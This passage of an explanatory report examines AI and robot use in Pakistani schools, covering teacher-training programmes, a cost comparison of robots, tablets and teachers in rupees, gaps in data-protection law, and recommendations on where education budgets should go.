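Punjab has opened AI and robotics laboratories in some of Lahore's government schools and plans to extend them across the province, according to Dunya News' *Punjab begins setting up labs to teach students artificial intelligence and robots*. Dunya News called the pilot a success but did not say how many laboratories had opened, what they cost or what pupils had learned in them.

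None of this requires an AI teacher. A human teacher can use a blackboard to explain how a language model works, and pupils can learn to program a motor without a talking robot.

### Teaching with AI

Most programmes that use AI for teaching give it to teachers rather than directly to pupils. The biggest is in Punjab, which planned workshops for 25,898 teachers, one from each government primary and elementary school, between 23 November and 3 December 2026. *AI schooling hinges on teacher training* (Lodhi, 2026) describes sessions on planning lessons, writing tests and using AI safely. Teachers had to bring their own phone or laptop, or a school tablet, and then train their colleagues on top of their normal work. A leader of the Punjab Teachers Union warned that poor internet and electricity could stop them from using what they had learned.

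In September 2025, Sindh announced a smaller scheme to train 3,500 teachers over six months in four districts, including the desert district of Tharparkar. State of Children's *Pakistan's First AI-based Teacher Training Programme Launched* reports that teachers would use Khanmigo to prepare lessons, worksheets and quizzes, with UNICEF paying. Tennessee's pupils mostly ignored the same brand of AI, but teachers have a better reason to use it because they have lessons to prepare. The training should have ended by the spring of 2026, and nobody seems to have published results.

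Khyber Pakhtunkhwa is the exception, with an "AI Teacher" for pupils. No one has described it as having a body. CW Pakistan's *KP Launches First Virtual School With AI Teacher In Pakistan* (2026) reports that officials call it a platform that pupils can use at any hour in Urdu, English and Pashto, covering English, maths and three sciences. The chief minister approved it in April 2026 as part of an online school with live and recorded lessons, after a pilot that included 46 schools. Out-of-school children can enrol as regular students. That could help a girl whose nearest secondary school is too far away, but the 30% of households without internet probably include many of the families the province most wants to reach.

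### Islamabad's lesson plans

The best-documented programme is in Islamabad. In 2024 the federal education ministry began working with Taleemabad, a Pakistani education technology company, through the National Institute of Excellence in Teacher Education. Taleemabad used AI to write lesson plans that matched the national curriculum, and teachers opened them in an app. The programme also included online training and classroom coaching. It reached 341 public schools, 4,044 teachers and nearly 98,000 pupils.

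The research organisation EdTech Hub evaluated the lesson plans and found that they saved teachers preparation time and made lessons more consistent. New teachers liked the step-by-step structure, but experienced teachers often found it too rigid. Some of them abandoned plans that clashed with their school's exam timetable.

Teachers rated the plans as better than their own, but the app's records showed low or inconsistent use. EdTech Hub also reported that 3,423 teachers, or 85%, had opened at least three plans. That is a low threshold, since a teacher can easily give three lessons in a morning. The account gives no pupil test scores, so it provides good evidence about what teachers will use but very little about what children learned.

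The complaint about rigid plans matters for robots too. Realbotix's chief executive imagined a teacher asking Sally what came next in the lesson. A new teacher in Islamabad might welcome that, but one with twenty years' experience would probably find a scripted robot even more irritating than a scripted app.

Teachers may do better with a general chatbot they can direct themselves. *The AI Assistant* (Hafeez and Zehra, 2025) describes a 90-minute workshop on using ChatGPT and similar tools, held for 20 teachers at a government girls' school in Karachi. The school had unreliable electricity, and the teachers used their own phones and paid for their own mobile data. About 70% said afterwards their lessons had improved and their workload had fallen. The teachers' favourite activity was making Urdu audio stories.

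The teachers were volunteers who already wanted to try AI, and their own trainers asked the questions. The reported 98% adoption rate cannot be exact, because 19 of the 20 teachers would be 95%. The study still shows that teachers can use AI in a school where a Wi-Fi robot would not work.

Tablets for pupils can also work in such schools. UNICEF's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a programme for 13,900 pupils in Balochistan and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, with more than 11,000 tablets, offline lessons, and solar power for 23 schools. Average scores rose from 26.7 to 57.4 in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and from 26.3 to 48.1 in Balochistan. UNICEF mentions no comparison group, so ordinary teaching over the same period may explain much of the rise. It lists a 15.5-point gain for low-performing pupils as a success for equity, but if that gain is measured on the same scale as the averages, these pupils gained less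 than the average pupil.

### A cost comparison in rupees

A fair comparison has to count how many pupils each option can serve at once, as well as its price. The cost of giving one pupil one hour is:

$$c = \frac{P/L + rP + S}{H \times n}$$

*P* is the purchase price, *L* is the lifetime in years, *r* is the yearly repair cost as a share of the price, and *S* is any yearly pay or subscription. *H* is the hours of use per year, and *n* is the number of pupils served at once.

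The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- A dollar costs PKR 280, close to the rate in late 2024.
- Robots last five years and tablets three, and yearly repairs cost 10% of the purchase price.
- The school uses everything for five hours a day, 200 days a year.
- A public school teacher earns PKR 60,000 a month and has a class of 32. Actual pay varies with province, grade and length of service.
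- A tablet costs PKR 40,000, and five pupils share it for an hour a day each.
- Tutoring software costs $15 per pupil a year, as the Khanmigo programme did in Tennessee.

| Option | Purchase price (PKR) | Cost per year (PKR) | Pupils at once | Cost per pupil-hour (PKR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamanca's robot and software | 16.1 million | 5.4 million | 1 | 5,400 |
| Miss Aini | 300,000 | 90,000 | 1 | 90 |
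| Cobot's robot waiter | 420,000 | 126,000 | 1 | 126, if it could tutor |
| Teacher | none | 720,000 | 32 | 23 |
| Tablet with tutoring software | 40,000 | 38,300 | 1 | 38 |

The Salamanca package would cost about as much each year as seven teachers, before shipping and import duty. The teachers' pay is the least certain assumption, but even at PKR 100,000 a month, the same money would pay for four teachers. That money would also give about 700 pupils an hour a day on a shared tablet, while the robot could give five pupils an hour a day. The package included tutoring software for pupils' laptops, which would lower the cost per pupil considerably if the school had the laptops, and this is a good argument for buying the software.

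Miss Aini would cost PKR 1.29 million a year, or PKR 1,290 per pupil-hour, if its monthly "salary" of PKR 100,000 was a real running cost. Without the salary, it looks inexpensive, so a school considering a similar robot should ask Happy Palace what the salary paid for. Cobot is a robot waiter, and its price doesn't include anything it would need to become a tutor.

A robot can also address a whole class. If 32 pupils shared one, Salamanca's robot would cost PKR 168 per pupil-hour and Miss Aini about PKR 3, which is much less than the teacher costs. But neither robot could supervise 32 children, so the school would still have to pay a teacher. It would have to pay a teacher with tablets too, though pupils can use those in the lesson the teacher is already giving.

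None of these figures measures learning. A student may learn as much in an hour with a good teacher as in several hours with a tablet, and nobody knows how much a student learns in an hour with Miss Aini.

### Rules for pupils' data

Pakistan has no data protection law in force, so a school could put a robot in front of children without breaking one. Khan (2026), in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law*, was still urging the government on 24 August to enact one, and there seems to be no news of its passage since.

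The federal cabinet approved a National AI Policy on 30 July 2025, as Business Recorder's *Federal cabinet approves National AI Policy 2025* (2025) reported. The text from the Ministry of Information Technology and Telecom provides for an AI Council and a cell to carry out the policy. The policy guides officials but is not a law that a parent could use against a school or a robot's manufacturer. A separate bill to regulate AI reached the Senate in September 2024 and was still in committee in March 2026, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

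Chambers also describes the 2023 draft data protection bill. If Parliament passed it unchanged, a school or supplier would have to check a child's age and get a parent's consent before processing the child's data. Suppliers could send ordinary personal data abroad only to countries with adequate protection, or under safeguards such as explicit consent. That would affect any robot that sends pupils' questions to a language model hosted abroad. Fines could reach $2 million.

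The bill would also ban tracking children and monitoring their behaviour, with limited exceptions. Its drafters probably had advertisers in mind, but a robot that records each pupil's answers and adapts the next lesson, as news reports claimed Miss Aini did, also tracks children in the ordinary sense of the word. Schools would need a clear exemption for marks and schoolwork, and a limit on how long a company could keep them.

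Government schools may get some data rules sooner. The ministry's draft Data Governance Policy would require notices that children can understand, restrict profiling, and involve parents "where required", according to *Govt seeks feedback on draft data governance policy 2026* (Profit, 2026). *Deconstructing Pakistan's Data Governance Draft Policy* (Leeza and Iqbal, 2026) still described it as a draft on 12 August. The policy covers data held by public bodies, so it would probably not protect pupils at a private school like Happy Palace.

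In *A data policy without a spine*, the lawyer Mohsin Saleem Ullah (2026) liked the policy's principles but doubted that citizens could use them. He objected that the Pakistan Digital Authority, barely a year old, would write the rules, enforce them and settle disputes between ministries, with no independent regulator. A parent whose child's conversations leaked would have no independent body to complain to.

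Existing law is of limited help. The constitution protects dignity and the privacy of the home, and the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act covers offences such as misusing someone's identity information. Khan objects that criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, whereas a data protection law would stop an organisation from collecting more data than it needs. Until Pakistan has such a law, a school's best protection is its contract with the supplier.

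Teachers' use of chatbots is a more urgent reason to write such rules than robots are. If a teacher in Punjab photographs a pupil's essay and asks a chatbot on their own phone to mark it, the child's work goes to a company the school has no contract with. This is likely to happen far more often than a conversation with a robot, because 25,898 teachers are due to be trained and then to train others. Lodhi reported that teachers wanted clear instructions on protecting children's information.

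### The case for robots, and for spending elsewhere first

The best argument for putting a robot in a Pakistani school is that children might want to build one. On 24 July 2026, the federal IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, urged students to take up robotics, engineering and maths. She said the prime minister had announced $20 million to promote robotics and advanced technologies, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan advancing rapidly in robotics, AI* (2026). The new curriculum includes robotics design, so schools will need machines for pupils to work on.

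Locally built machines suit that purpose well. Pupils could meet the engineer, most of the money would stay in Pakistan, and a school in Karachi could get a robot's broken arm repaired without sending it to the United States. This is a reason to have a few robots in robotics courses, even ones that can't speak.

Language is a weaker reason for using a robot, though it matters a great deal in Pakistan. A child who speaks Sindhi or Pashto at home may struggle with a textbook in Urdu or English, and a patient tutor who could explain it in both languages would be valuable. But software can do this without a robot, and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa's platform offers Pashto that way. A robot that listens would also make more mistakes with a child's spoken Urdu or Sindhi than software would with typed text.

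Where a school has only one teacher, hiring a second should come first. No robot or tablet could do the job of a second teacher, who could teach half the grades, notice that a child had stopped coming, and keep the school open when the other teacher was ill. At the assumed pay, the yearly cost of Salamanca's package would pay for a second teacher in seven such schools.

Software is the better next purchase for a school that has enough teachers and some way to charge a device. The closest model for a Pakistani government school is the trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils shared devices in lessons their teachers led. Buying licences alone would probably waste money, because teachers in Islamabad often left plans unopened even though they considered them better than their own. Part of the budget should pay for coaching, and for someone to change the plans when teachers report that the plans don't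 fit the exam timetable.

The evidence for software also has gaps. Pakistan's teacher programmes have mostly reported how many people they trained or how teachers felt. The Quetta trial of AI-assisted teaching tests pupils and has a comparison group, so it should give ministers a much better idea of whether helping teachers also helps children. Punjab could learn something similar at little cost by choosing at random which schools get follow-up support after the workshops, then comparing pupils' marks in schools with and without it a year later.
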